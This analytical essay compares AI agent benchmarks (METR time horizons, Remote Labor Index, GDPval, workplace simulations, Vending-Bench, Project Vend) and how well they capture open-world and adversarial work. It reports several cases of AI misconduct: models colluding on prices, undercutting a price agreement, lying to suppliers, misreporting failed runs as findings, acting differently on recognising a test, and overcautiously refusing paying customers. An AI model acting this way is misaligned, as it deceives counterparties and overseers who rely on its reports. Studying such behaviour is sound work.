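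These results make it more plausible that the flat line in the Remote Labor Index is real, but the MIT tasks were much simpler in form. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words, without producing files or dealing with anyone. An answer that short might describe a week of work without completing it, in which case the ratings would miss much of what makes long work hard. But Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could also have made long tasks harder to answer well.

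### Few successes and uncertain hours

Low scores could also make the index look flat, because a model that fails almost every project can't do much worse on long ones. GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects. If there were five groups, that would average three successes each, and one or two lucky results could reverse the trend.

Fable 5's results are more informative. If human project times follow the log-normal distribution that the Center for AI Safety describes, their mean and median imply a standard deviation of about two doublings. With that spread and 38 successes in 240 projects, the 95% margin of error for β would be about ±0.18. An estimate near zero would then rule out METR's 0.6 and probably 0.25, but not the 0.08 from the MIT study. For GPT-5.5, the margin would be about ±0.27.

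The human times may also be inaccurate because the freelancers reported their own hours. If everyone overstated their hours by a factor of two, the curve would shift but keep its slope. Random errors flatten the curve because they mix some short projects in with the long ones and vice versa.

Estimates of how long tasks take people can differ substantially. For the 220 released GDPval tasks, the median is 5 hours in GDPval's own table but 2.34 hours in estimates from the data company Snorkel AI, published with *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). If the Remote Labor Index times were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a true slope of 0.6 would be measured as roughly 0.26, which should still be detectable in Fable 5's results. In the MIT study, the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's slope.

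Neither a small sample nor inaccurate task times seems enough on its own to hide a slope as steep as METR's, but the two combined with a changing mix of fields might be. The July test is good evidence against giving a model a single time horizon for all remote work, but much weaker evidence that task length doesn't matter within a field.

GDPval shows the opposite pattern, even though its times are also self-reported. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily on longer ones. The effect of length may be easier to see in GDPval because its tasks are more alike in form, and most require office documents. But the tasks come from 44 occupations, and the AI's results vary a lot between them. If the mix of tasks changes with length, that could have created the decline in GDPval, just as it could have hidden one in the Remote Labor Index.

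### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's 2025 study used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons outside its own tasks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and software ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months.

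Some of these estimates assume that longer tasks are harder rather than testing it. When only an overall score was available for a benchmark, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It had to do this for OSWorld, a test of computer use, so the very short horizon there depends partly on that assumption.

Where METR could check the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, it sometimes failed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. A question about a long film may need no more reasoning than one about a short clip, and a person can skip through the film to find the answer. Pay was also not a reliable measure of difficulty, since the success of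 OpenAI's o1 on the freelance software jobs in SWE-Lancer did not correlate significantly with what they paid.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a newer study of computer use, found that AI did much worse on tasks that take people longer, with some exceptions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models plotted in the paper completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

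But 44% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were also hard for the models, meaning that models averaged less than 30% partial credit. Only 11% were easy, with an average above 70%. One booking task has a pop-up advertisement that keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time the AI has taken a screenshot and decided where to click, the button has moved. XLANG Lab concludes that horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only nine of these quick tasks, so the share that is hard for AI is very uncertain.

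*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that length also matters in office work. This benchmark from the Chinese company Baidu has 100 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations. At least two people did each task without AI, and the task's length is the average of the two fastest acceptable times. A typical task took 2.3 hours. Programs scored the finished files. The best human attempts averaged 27.8 out of 100, and the best model tested, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.9. Zhou and colleagues didn't test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

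Scores fell on longer tasks for both people and models, but more sharply for models. Graders for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare the AI's work with a person's. If people also do worse on long projects, an AI could match them equally often at every length even as the work of both got worse. A fixed standard, like the one in most of METR's tasks, would show the decline.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, without using human times. On METR's original 170 tasks, the logarithm of the time people took explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. That is a strong relationship, but strong relationships are easier to find when task lengths range from seconds to many hours.

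Liu and colleagues also drew curves for GDPval, and these were much flatter than the curves for METR's tasks. But they calculated GDPval's human times from the difficulty estimates, so harder tasks counted as longer by definition. The curves therefore can't show whether GDPval tasks that really take people longer are harder for AI.

### Tasks of the same length can differ greatly

Even in software, task length leaves much of an AI's success unexplained. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. METR has since expanded the set, but it is less varied than the number of tasks suggests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families, with up to 20 similar tasks in each.

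Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty for AI, as GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results suggested, and we can measure how much by having the AI repeat each task. METR's curve is the same whether an AI has a 50% chance of solving each four-hour task or always solves half of them and never solves the rest. If the AI tries each task twice, however, it will succeed both times on about 25% of the tasks in the first case and 50% in the second.

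METR's data are closer to the second case. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which all attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. It also cites another analysis, which found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a β of 0.6 would imply a factor of almost seven.

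The same ambiguity affects what we can infer from a horizon about a long plan. Some researchers have read METR's curves as evidence that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that the curves can't show this. They could look the same if the AI's hourly risk of failure stayed constant within each task but was lower on easier tasks, because the tasks it survived longest would then mostly be the easy ones.

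Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts suggests that, for five leading models in METR's older data, either the risk of failure rises during a task or human time measures difficulty only loosely. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. The results from the newer data depend on how METR obtained the human times.

### Whether the measures rise together

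Models with long horizons also tend to do well on other measures. For example, both the horizon and the automation rate rose from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and again from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues report that METR's horizons also correlate with an ability score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, using the approach behind its Capabilities Index. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of horizons and Remote Labor Index scores across many models.

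Such correlations don't show that the tests measure the same ability. GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are also in order of release, and newer models usually benefit from more computing power and better training, which improve many abilities at once. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but it wouldn't help predict which of two ten-year-olds reads better.

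A more revealing comparison is between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which were released only about two months apart. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, nearly twice Opus 5.5's rate of about 21.3%. But Fable 5.2 showed no advantage on GDPval-AA, which uses AI judges to grade GDPval's office tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 36 points higher there, a difference close to the margin of error.

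Similar statistical methods can rank models differently. Epoch's score put Gemini 3 Pro first, while Liu and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it. They suspect the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. A general score is a good guide to which models are broadly stronger, but it can't replace a test of a particular ability.

### What a horizon can still forecast

Defenders of time horizons can accept most of these findings. METR itself expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. If an AI's horizon is minutes in audio and days in coding, its success on a mixed set of projects will depend mainly on the field. Success could therefore fall steeply with project length within each field even if the Remote Labor Index shows no such trend overall.

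A horizon could also be useful for forecasting even if its exact value is doubtful. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues that a few noisy tasks can't overturn the case for exponential growth, because it is based on a six-year trend and similar trends in other data. METR's 2025 study found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Liu and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about six months from model results on several benchmarks, but this check is only partly independent because they used METR's human times to set the scale.

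Computer use offers a modest test of such forecasts. In 2025, METR estimated that AI's ability at computer use was about two years behind its ability in mathematics and software but improving at a similar rate. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. That score is roughly what steady growth from a low starting point would produce. The same model completed only 20.6% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

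Forecasting this way requires a slope that is fairly stable and steep enough. Mertens and colleagues found almost the same slope for leading models from 2023 and 2024 as for those from 2025, but it was so shallow that the horizon became misleading. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 22-fold in a year, while their success rate on tasks of any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself.

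## How much of the open world these tests contain

An AI's score depends partly on how much of the job somebody did before the test began. Suppose a manager asks a new employee to find out why customers in one region have stopped renewing their contracts. The employee has to work out what would count as an answer and track down records that nobody has collected. Some are in an unfamiliar program, and a colleague has to explain the codes in them. Partway through, the company changes its prices. Then the employee notices that an early spreadsheet counted some customers twice and has to redo the analysis. A month later, the employee still has to remember the manager's question.

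This job draws on seven parts of open-world competence. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each of four kinds of test requires each part. The last column covers tests that Epoch AI built from its own staff's work.

| Part of open-world competence | METR's horizon tasks | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what is wanted | Little | Some | Some | Much |
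| Finding missing information | Some | Little | Little | Much |
| Handling unfamiliar tools and formats | Some | Some | Much | Some |
| Responding to a changing setting | Little | None | None | Little |
| Recovering from errors | Much | Some | Much | Much |
| Dealing with people | None | None | None | None |
| Keeping a goal over weeks | Little | Little | Little | Little |

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so the AI rarely has to guess what anyone wants. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave more to its judgment, such as how an animation should look, but they supply nearly all the facts it needs.

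A few GDPval tasks and freelance projects would take a person more than two weeks. But in the July 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, an AI had at most 24 hours for each project, and no client changed the brief. An AI that works this fast may need less ability to stay on course than a person doing the same project. Speed doesn't help when the goal depends on slow events, such as a supplier's delivery or a court's decision.

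### METR's 16 signs of a messy task

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of these differences within METR's own tasks. They listed 16 features that they expected to affect how well AI does and to be more common in real work than in their tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the tasks that take people at least a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

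| Source of messiness | Features |
|---|---|
| The goal | The instructions leave important parts of the scoring unclear; the result has to be useful in ways they don't mention; a program alone can't score it |
| The situation | The AI has to gather information it couldn't have known beforehand; it has no ready way to check its answer; it can't easily tell which effects its own actions caused; an unusual constraint makes the task less routine |
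| Mistakes | The task uses up a limited resource; the AI can't easily return to the starting point; a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half |
| The surroundings | The setting changes even if the AI does nothing; the AI has to coordinate with others or run several processes in real time; other agents or programs exploit its weak play |
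| Other features | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; the AI has to modify itself or build its own tool; the AI has to improve its own general ability |

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI systems did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8.1%, so the success rate on the messiest tasks would be about 39% lower than on tasks of the same length and average messiness. Extending this trend to the research paper would put its success rate 47 to 96% lower, but METR had no tasks that messy to test whether the trend holds. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

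The 8.1% may be too high, because the researchers chose features that they thought made tasks hard for the models of the time. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores, which makes the effects of messiness and length harder to separate.

Messiness did not seem to slow progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the set. This is one of the better arguments for using METR's trend to forecast progress on messy work, at least when that work is no messier than METR's own tasks.

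*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later attempt to explain which tasks are hard for AI, had little success. GPT-5.4 rated each of METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, including whether the AI could easily check its score and whether the task called for new ideas. The analysis compared these ratings with the results of four models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Almost none of the features were clearly related to whether the models did better or worse than task length predicted. The one exception, whether known methods were enough to solve the task, was barely significant on one of three measures.

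The post attributes the null result mainly to its method and to METR's narrow range of tasks. The effect of a feature is hard to estimate when almost no tasks have it, so the result doesn't show that these features are unimportant in ordinary work.

A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an AI. In one task, the AI had to find a number in a folder of research papers. METR made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the name of the relevant report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the ARA report, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. METR made only about a hundred runs, so part of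 the rise may be luck.

Current models can also do well in a long task where mistakes have serious consequences, provided the rules are fixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which a player makes a long series of decisions to build a good deck of cards. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that level but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. It won 35% at the hardest level of the sequel, which came out in 2026 and which models know less about. That level is easier than the hardest one in the original game, and top players win about 95% of runs there.

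### How often METR's tasks punish weak play

Only one of the 16 features concerns opponents. The raters judged whether a task involves "competing against other agents or programs that will actively exploit weakness" in the AI's behavior or output.

This feature was evidently rare. Kwa and colleagues write that no task required cooperating or competing with people or other agents. The closest cases are the five tasks that require code able to withstand an adversary. They fit the definition because it covers weaknesses in the AI's output. If no other tasks fit, about 5% of the rated tasks had the feature.

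We therefore can't use the 8.1% figure to estimate how much opposition would lower an AI's success rate. The figure is an average over features that mostly don't involve opposition, and it weights them equally, even though an opponent who exploits every mistake could matter much more than an unclear scoring rule.

### An employer's own tasks

A test can include more of the open world by using an organization's own work, when the instructions leave out much of the necessary knowledge. METR tried this with five issues from its own code. The simplest, adding comments to ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes. An outside contractor needed 93 minutes, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. The models, from 2024, showed better knowledge of the programming tools than the contractors did but had trouble with the project's wider context.

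In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho took the idea further by proposing to pick tasks that people regularly do at work and check from time to time how well AI does them. He tried three of his own tasks in February 2026. The AI failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The Epoch Automation Reports extend this test to other people's jobs. In the October 2026 edition, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that the models each received about as much context as a new hire would, along with their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

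Epoch graded the work against lists of the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to an AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%, but Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so the 65% doesn't mean that AI was about two thirds of the way to doing the jobs. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. The best models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that required judgment. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined work.

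In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, which caused 22% of the runs to end without an answer, but it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

This error is harder to recover from than a crash. When METR examined samples of failed runs for its 2025 paper, an early version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But a crash produces an error message, whereas GPT-6 Astra's experiment produced a complete set of wrong results. To catch the mistake, the model would have had to treat the many missing answers as a sign of a problem and check its own work. Someone reading only the final report might have believed the finding.

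Fable 5.1 had trouble working out what Epoch wanted. It received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to design a new one in the same style. Its graphic was cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart. No one can specify in an instruction exactly how much to leave out of a graphic, so a designer has to learn that from the examples.

Epoch removed one task because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. An employer's reliance on the result is stronger evidence of useful ability than a high benchmark score.

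Removing such tasks also keeps the average down. If the chart task had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks, and all tasks had equal weight, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. The difference is small for now, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the average could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the work. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would then be a better measure of progress.

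Hong reports that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee in the November follow-up. Yet Fable 5.2 had a reported automation rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

These results are compatible. A model could do several of Epoch's tasks well and still fall short of the standard overall, whereas the automation rate counts every accepted project. The freelance projects also include a lot of design and animation, while much of Epoch's work is research. But one would expect this contrast if a complete brief made a job much easier for AI.

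Epoch's evidence is limited to 11 tasks at one research organization, where judgment may matter more than in most offices. The test is also stricter than real employment because it allows only one attempt, while a new hire would normally get comments on a first draft.

### Simulated workplaces

Simulated workplaces let the AI ask a colleague a question, which none of the tests in the first table allows. The best known is TheAgentCompany, a 2025 benchmark that imitates a small software company with internal websites, code repositories and a chat program. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which builds on it, explains that language models play the coworkers, and the AI can message them for help or information. Each task has several checkpoints, so an AI that finds the right person but misunderstands the answer still gets partial credit.

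However, the company exists only for the test. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each task creates or resets its own environment, so a mistake on one task never affects the next. The company also has no operating history, and its employees don't each see a different part of it. In a real company, people often have to ask a colleague because the colleague has seen something they haven't.

*MiniCorp* (2026) adds that the coworkers in TheAgentCompany follow scripts. It similarly criticizes GDPval because each task is a single deliverable with no continuing business around it.

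Newer simulations try to fill some of these gaps. In *AutoBuddy* (November 2026), the AI takes over one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files and must work out what needs doing. A language model first describes an imaginary organization, including its business, size and computer systems. The simulation then creates positions, each with its own role and access rights, and then events that affect the work. A program calculates the correct outcome of each event from fixed rules, but the AI sees only the evidence and messages that would reach the employee.

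In one illustration, an AI lab finishes three training runs and decides that staff may compare only runs that used the same data. An AI asked to compare runs would have to know the rule and check the data before answering. This is closer to the new employee's problem than anything in GDPval, where the request itself describes the task.

*The Agent's First Day* (2026) reports scores on Trainee-Bench, a simulation with 50 changing workplace scenarios of two to six tasks each. The simulation tests whether AI systems can cope with uncertainty, explore on their own and learn from experience.

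| Model | Success rate | Score with partial credit | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 63% | 232 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 59% | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 49% | 62 |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 54% | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 38% | 51 |

Every model scored much higher on partial credit than on full successes, so models often made progress without finishing the job. Gemini 3 Flash made about three times as many tool calls as Claude Sonnet 4. This persistence may explain some of its lead but can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 also made more calls than Claude Sonnet 4 and succeeded slightly less often.

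All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI could do in late 2026. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since those models came out, and scores in workplace simulations may well have too.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how well an AI could work with real colleagues. A real colleague may be on holiday, misremember a figure or resent the question, and, unlike a simulated one, has something to lose if the AI gets what it wants. AI systems face more of these difficulties in experiments where they run actual small businesses.

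### Whether paid work is closer to the open world

The strongest argument for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the variety of their tasks. An AI that can edit a film, draw a floor plan and write a nursing care plan has shown breadth that software tasks can't test. None of METR's original tasks required a mouse, while many freelance projects use professional programs that people operate through menus and windows. The input files also come from actual work and can be awkward to use.

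METR's list of 16 messy features allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of test. The engagement-ring project would probably have five of them. It comes from real life, people judge the result, the design has to work as a ring in ways the client may not have mentioned, the brief doesn't say how graders will weigh different faults, and the AI can't easily check its answer. Five is above the average of 3.2 for METR's tasks but well within their range.

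Four of those five features concern what counts as good work, and the project has few that concern finding things out, coping with change or avoiding irreversible mistakes. The client has already chosen the stone and the metals, the measurements are in the file, and the AI can start again as often as its budget allows. The researchers excluded projects that require contact with the client, so the index doesn't measure whether an AI could get these details from a client.

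Some of METR's tasks demand more exploration. In two, the AI must work out a hidden mathematical function, and each test of the function uses up a limited resource or has some other downside. The AI must decide what to try next and when it knows enough. These two tasks were among the hardest of their length for the models in the 2025 study. In another task, which takes a person about an hour, the AI gets examples of data files before and after a conversion and must infer the rules.

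These tasks exposed weaknesses that a complete brief would have hidden. In a task about a programming interface, the models could read the instructions in a file on the same computer, but they typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. In a security puzzle, they had to read a file in an unknown text encoding and tried one encoding after another. METR never saw a model run the standard command that would have identified the right one. Newer models may no longer do this, but a test that supplies all the information in advance would give little evidence of the change.

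On balance, the paid-work measures are better evidence that an AI can produce many kinds of work to a client's standard, but a high automation rate would be weak evidence that it could work without a brief. METR's more exploratory tasks are better evidence that an AI can find out what it needs to know, though a long time horizon in software would be weak evidence that it could satisfy clients in other fields.

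Researchers could measure how much the brief matters by giving an AI the same freelance project twice, once with the full brief and once with only the client's first message. In the second version, the client would answer questions but not volunteer information. OpenAI's test with shortened GDPval requests came close to this, but it didn't include a client GPT-5 could question.

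## What changes when other agents resist

Nobody in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index gains if the AI fails. A client who answers questions only when asked makes a freelance project harder, but still wants it to succeed. If an AI is bad at modeling the prongs of an engagement ring, someone who wanted it to fail would respond by asking for more prongs, but the client doesn't.

Graders aren't opponents either, because they judge the finished work once and the AI never has to deal with what they do next. GDPval counts "wins" against a professional, but the professional finished the reference deliverable before the AI began and never saw the AI's version. GDPval-AA's Elo scores similarly come from comparing files that two models made separately, unlike chess Elo scores, which come from games where each side answers the other's moves.

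When a task involves an opponent, its difficulty depends on who the opponent is. Beating a grandmaster at chess is far harder than beating a beginner, though the rules are the same. The opponent's information and resources matter as well as their skill. A lawyer is harder to beat if they have seen the other side's emails or have ten assistants.

Time horizons have the same problem, because the time it takes to win a lawsuit depends on how hard the other side fights. Success on a contested task depends on both the agent and its opponent, so neither a success rate nor a time horizon means much without a named opponent.

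### A game with two routes and one guard

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by route A, which works 90% of the time, or route B, which works 60% of the time. In a test without a defender, the agent would take A and score 90%. Now suppose a defender can guard one route and cut that route's success rate to 10%. If the agent always takes A, the defender will learn to guard A, and the agent will succeed only 10% of the time.

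The agent can do better by choosing at random. If it takes A with probability p, its chance of success is:

With the guard on A: 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

With the guard on B: 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Taking A more often lowers the agent's chance of success when the guard is on A and raises it when the guard is on B. The agent's guaranteed chance of success is therefore highest where these two chances are equal, at p = 5/13, or about 38%. It then succeeds about 41% of the time wherever the guard stands. A defender who guards A about 62% of the time can hold the agent to the same 41%, so neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

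The table shows how the same two strategies do against different defenders.

| Defender | Agent always takes A | Agent takes A 38% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Always guards B | 90% | 41% |
| Guards A or B with equal probability | 50% | 41% |
| Always guards A | 10% | 41% |
| Sees the agent's choice before guarding | 10% | 10% |
| Has enough guards for both routes | 10% | 10% |

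An agent that always takes A could score anywhere from 10% to 90% without changing its behavior. Randomizing protects it from a defender who has learned its habits, but not from one who can watch it choose or who can guard everything. Randomizing also lowers the agent's score by 18 points when there is no defender, so the more careful strategy would rank lower in an unopposed test.

The defender also changes which improvements are worth making, because a good second option matters much more when someone can block the first. If better training raised route A's unguarded success rate from 90% to 99%, the agent's score on an unopposed test would rise by the full nine points, but its guaranteed success against the defender would rise only from 41% to 42%. The same nine-point improvement to route B would raise guaranteed success to 44% but leave the unopposed score unchanged, because the agent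 never takes B in that test.

### Competition under rules

Opponents differ in what they want and what they can do. Competitors want the same customers or prize as the AI, and rules limit how they can compete. A deceptive counterparty deals with the AI directly and profits by misleading it. People who organize to resist the AI know they are under threat, and they can share what they learn, change the rules and cut off its access.

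Competition is the easiest form of resistance to set up. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the research group Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the model's account at the end. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score.

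Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports three models' September results on both versions. The solo figures are averages of six runs, and the Arena figures are averages of four games.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

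All three models earned less when they had rivals nearby, presumably because they had to share customers and cut prices. GPT-6 Sol led in both versions and won three of the four Arena games. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 swapped places, but they finished within $200 of each other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. How well these models did alone was a fair guide to how well they did against each other.

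The balances still depend on which other agents are playing. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and never took part. A competitor would probably earn more against a model that tries to keep prices high than against one that keeps cutting them.

Agents may also break agreements to gain an advantage. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an Andon Labs simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. This tactic works only if rivals rely on the agreement, and rivals that remembered being undercut would be harder to fool again.

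Direct conflict can reward different behavior from ordinary work. Liang (2026), in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, put 11 language models into a two-dimensional battle royale, a game in which the last survivor wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the 30 games, while an average player would have won about 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and revealing its location to the others. Liang would still prefer Claude for most real uses, where such openness is an advantage.

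Three of the 11 models never won a game. This is weaker evidence of low ability than it looks, because an average player has about a 6% chance of winning none of 30 games.

Real markets add another difficulty because customers can ignore the AI. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models think up businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, which Andon Labs published on December 5. Three models each ran five businesses with $1,000 in starting capital apiece. All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models.

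GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite making no sales, mainly because it spent little. It lost an average of $89 per business. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon made the remaining sale and lost $256.

Other businesses were competing for the same customers, but probably none of them noticed the AI's shops or reacted to them. Fable's problem was that only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, it would have made about 26 sales, and at the same average price the extra revenue would have nearly covered its losses. An AI can therefore do poorly in a real market even when nobody is working against it. The failures here were mostly of open-world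 competence, and a business that ran for longer than three days might have overcome some of them.

### Deception by a counterparty

Vending-Bench 2 also has suppliers who try to exploit the AI by quoting unreasonable prices or switching the goods after a deal, and even the honest ones bargain. Good suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs found that the best models kept working steadily all year and got good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance on the September leaderboard, $15,515. The record had been rising by about $822 a month, so AI systems are evidently getting better at dealing with dishonest simulated suppliers.

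A high automation rate doesn't guarantee success when other agents resist. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as GPT-6 Astra, yet it ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Running a shop for a year also takes planning and stock control, so the suppliers' behavior can't account for the whole difference between the two results.

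Fable 5.2 also identified the situation as a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a reference price, a baseline sales level and a fixed price sensitivity. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap and questioned whether its trading partners were real. 新智元 points out that it was partly right, since the published description mentions dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. A simulated opponent whose behavior has been published is easier to prepare for than a person, although knowing about the benchmark seems to have made Fable overcautious here.

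The AI can be the dishonest party too. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested and not received. The new supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice, so a high balance may partly reflect how gullible the simulated suppliers are. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra earned more without lying.

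People have been much more inventive than simulated suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by Claudius, a modified version of Claude. The customers, mostly Anthropic employees who could message it on Slack, talked it into handing out many discount codes and then into reducing prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

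Claudius offered employees a 25% discount even though they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius praised the argument, but Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes, and the shop lost money over time. Some of Claudius's errors involved no trickery. For example, it kept charging $3.00 for a Coke Zero after a customer mentioned that the employee fridge beside the shop had the same drink for free.

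In the second phase, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures made the shop profitable, The Decoder reports, but people could still manipulate it. In a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, according to a reporter's account in To Vima, including a PlayStation 5 that the staff had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". The journalists also staged a boardroom coup against Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that supervised Claudius as chief executive.

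The journalists came closer to real adversaries than any simulated supplier did, because they worked together and could build on whatever had already fooled the AI. The contrast with the profitable office shop fits the idea that success depends on both the AI and the people it deals with, though the software and circumstances may also have differed. However, the journalists had nothing to lose, and Anthropic's red team, whose job is to find weaknesses, had designed the project to see what would go wrong. The models also date from 2025 (the first shopkeeper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and newer ones may be harder to talk into bad deals.

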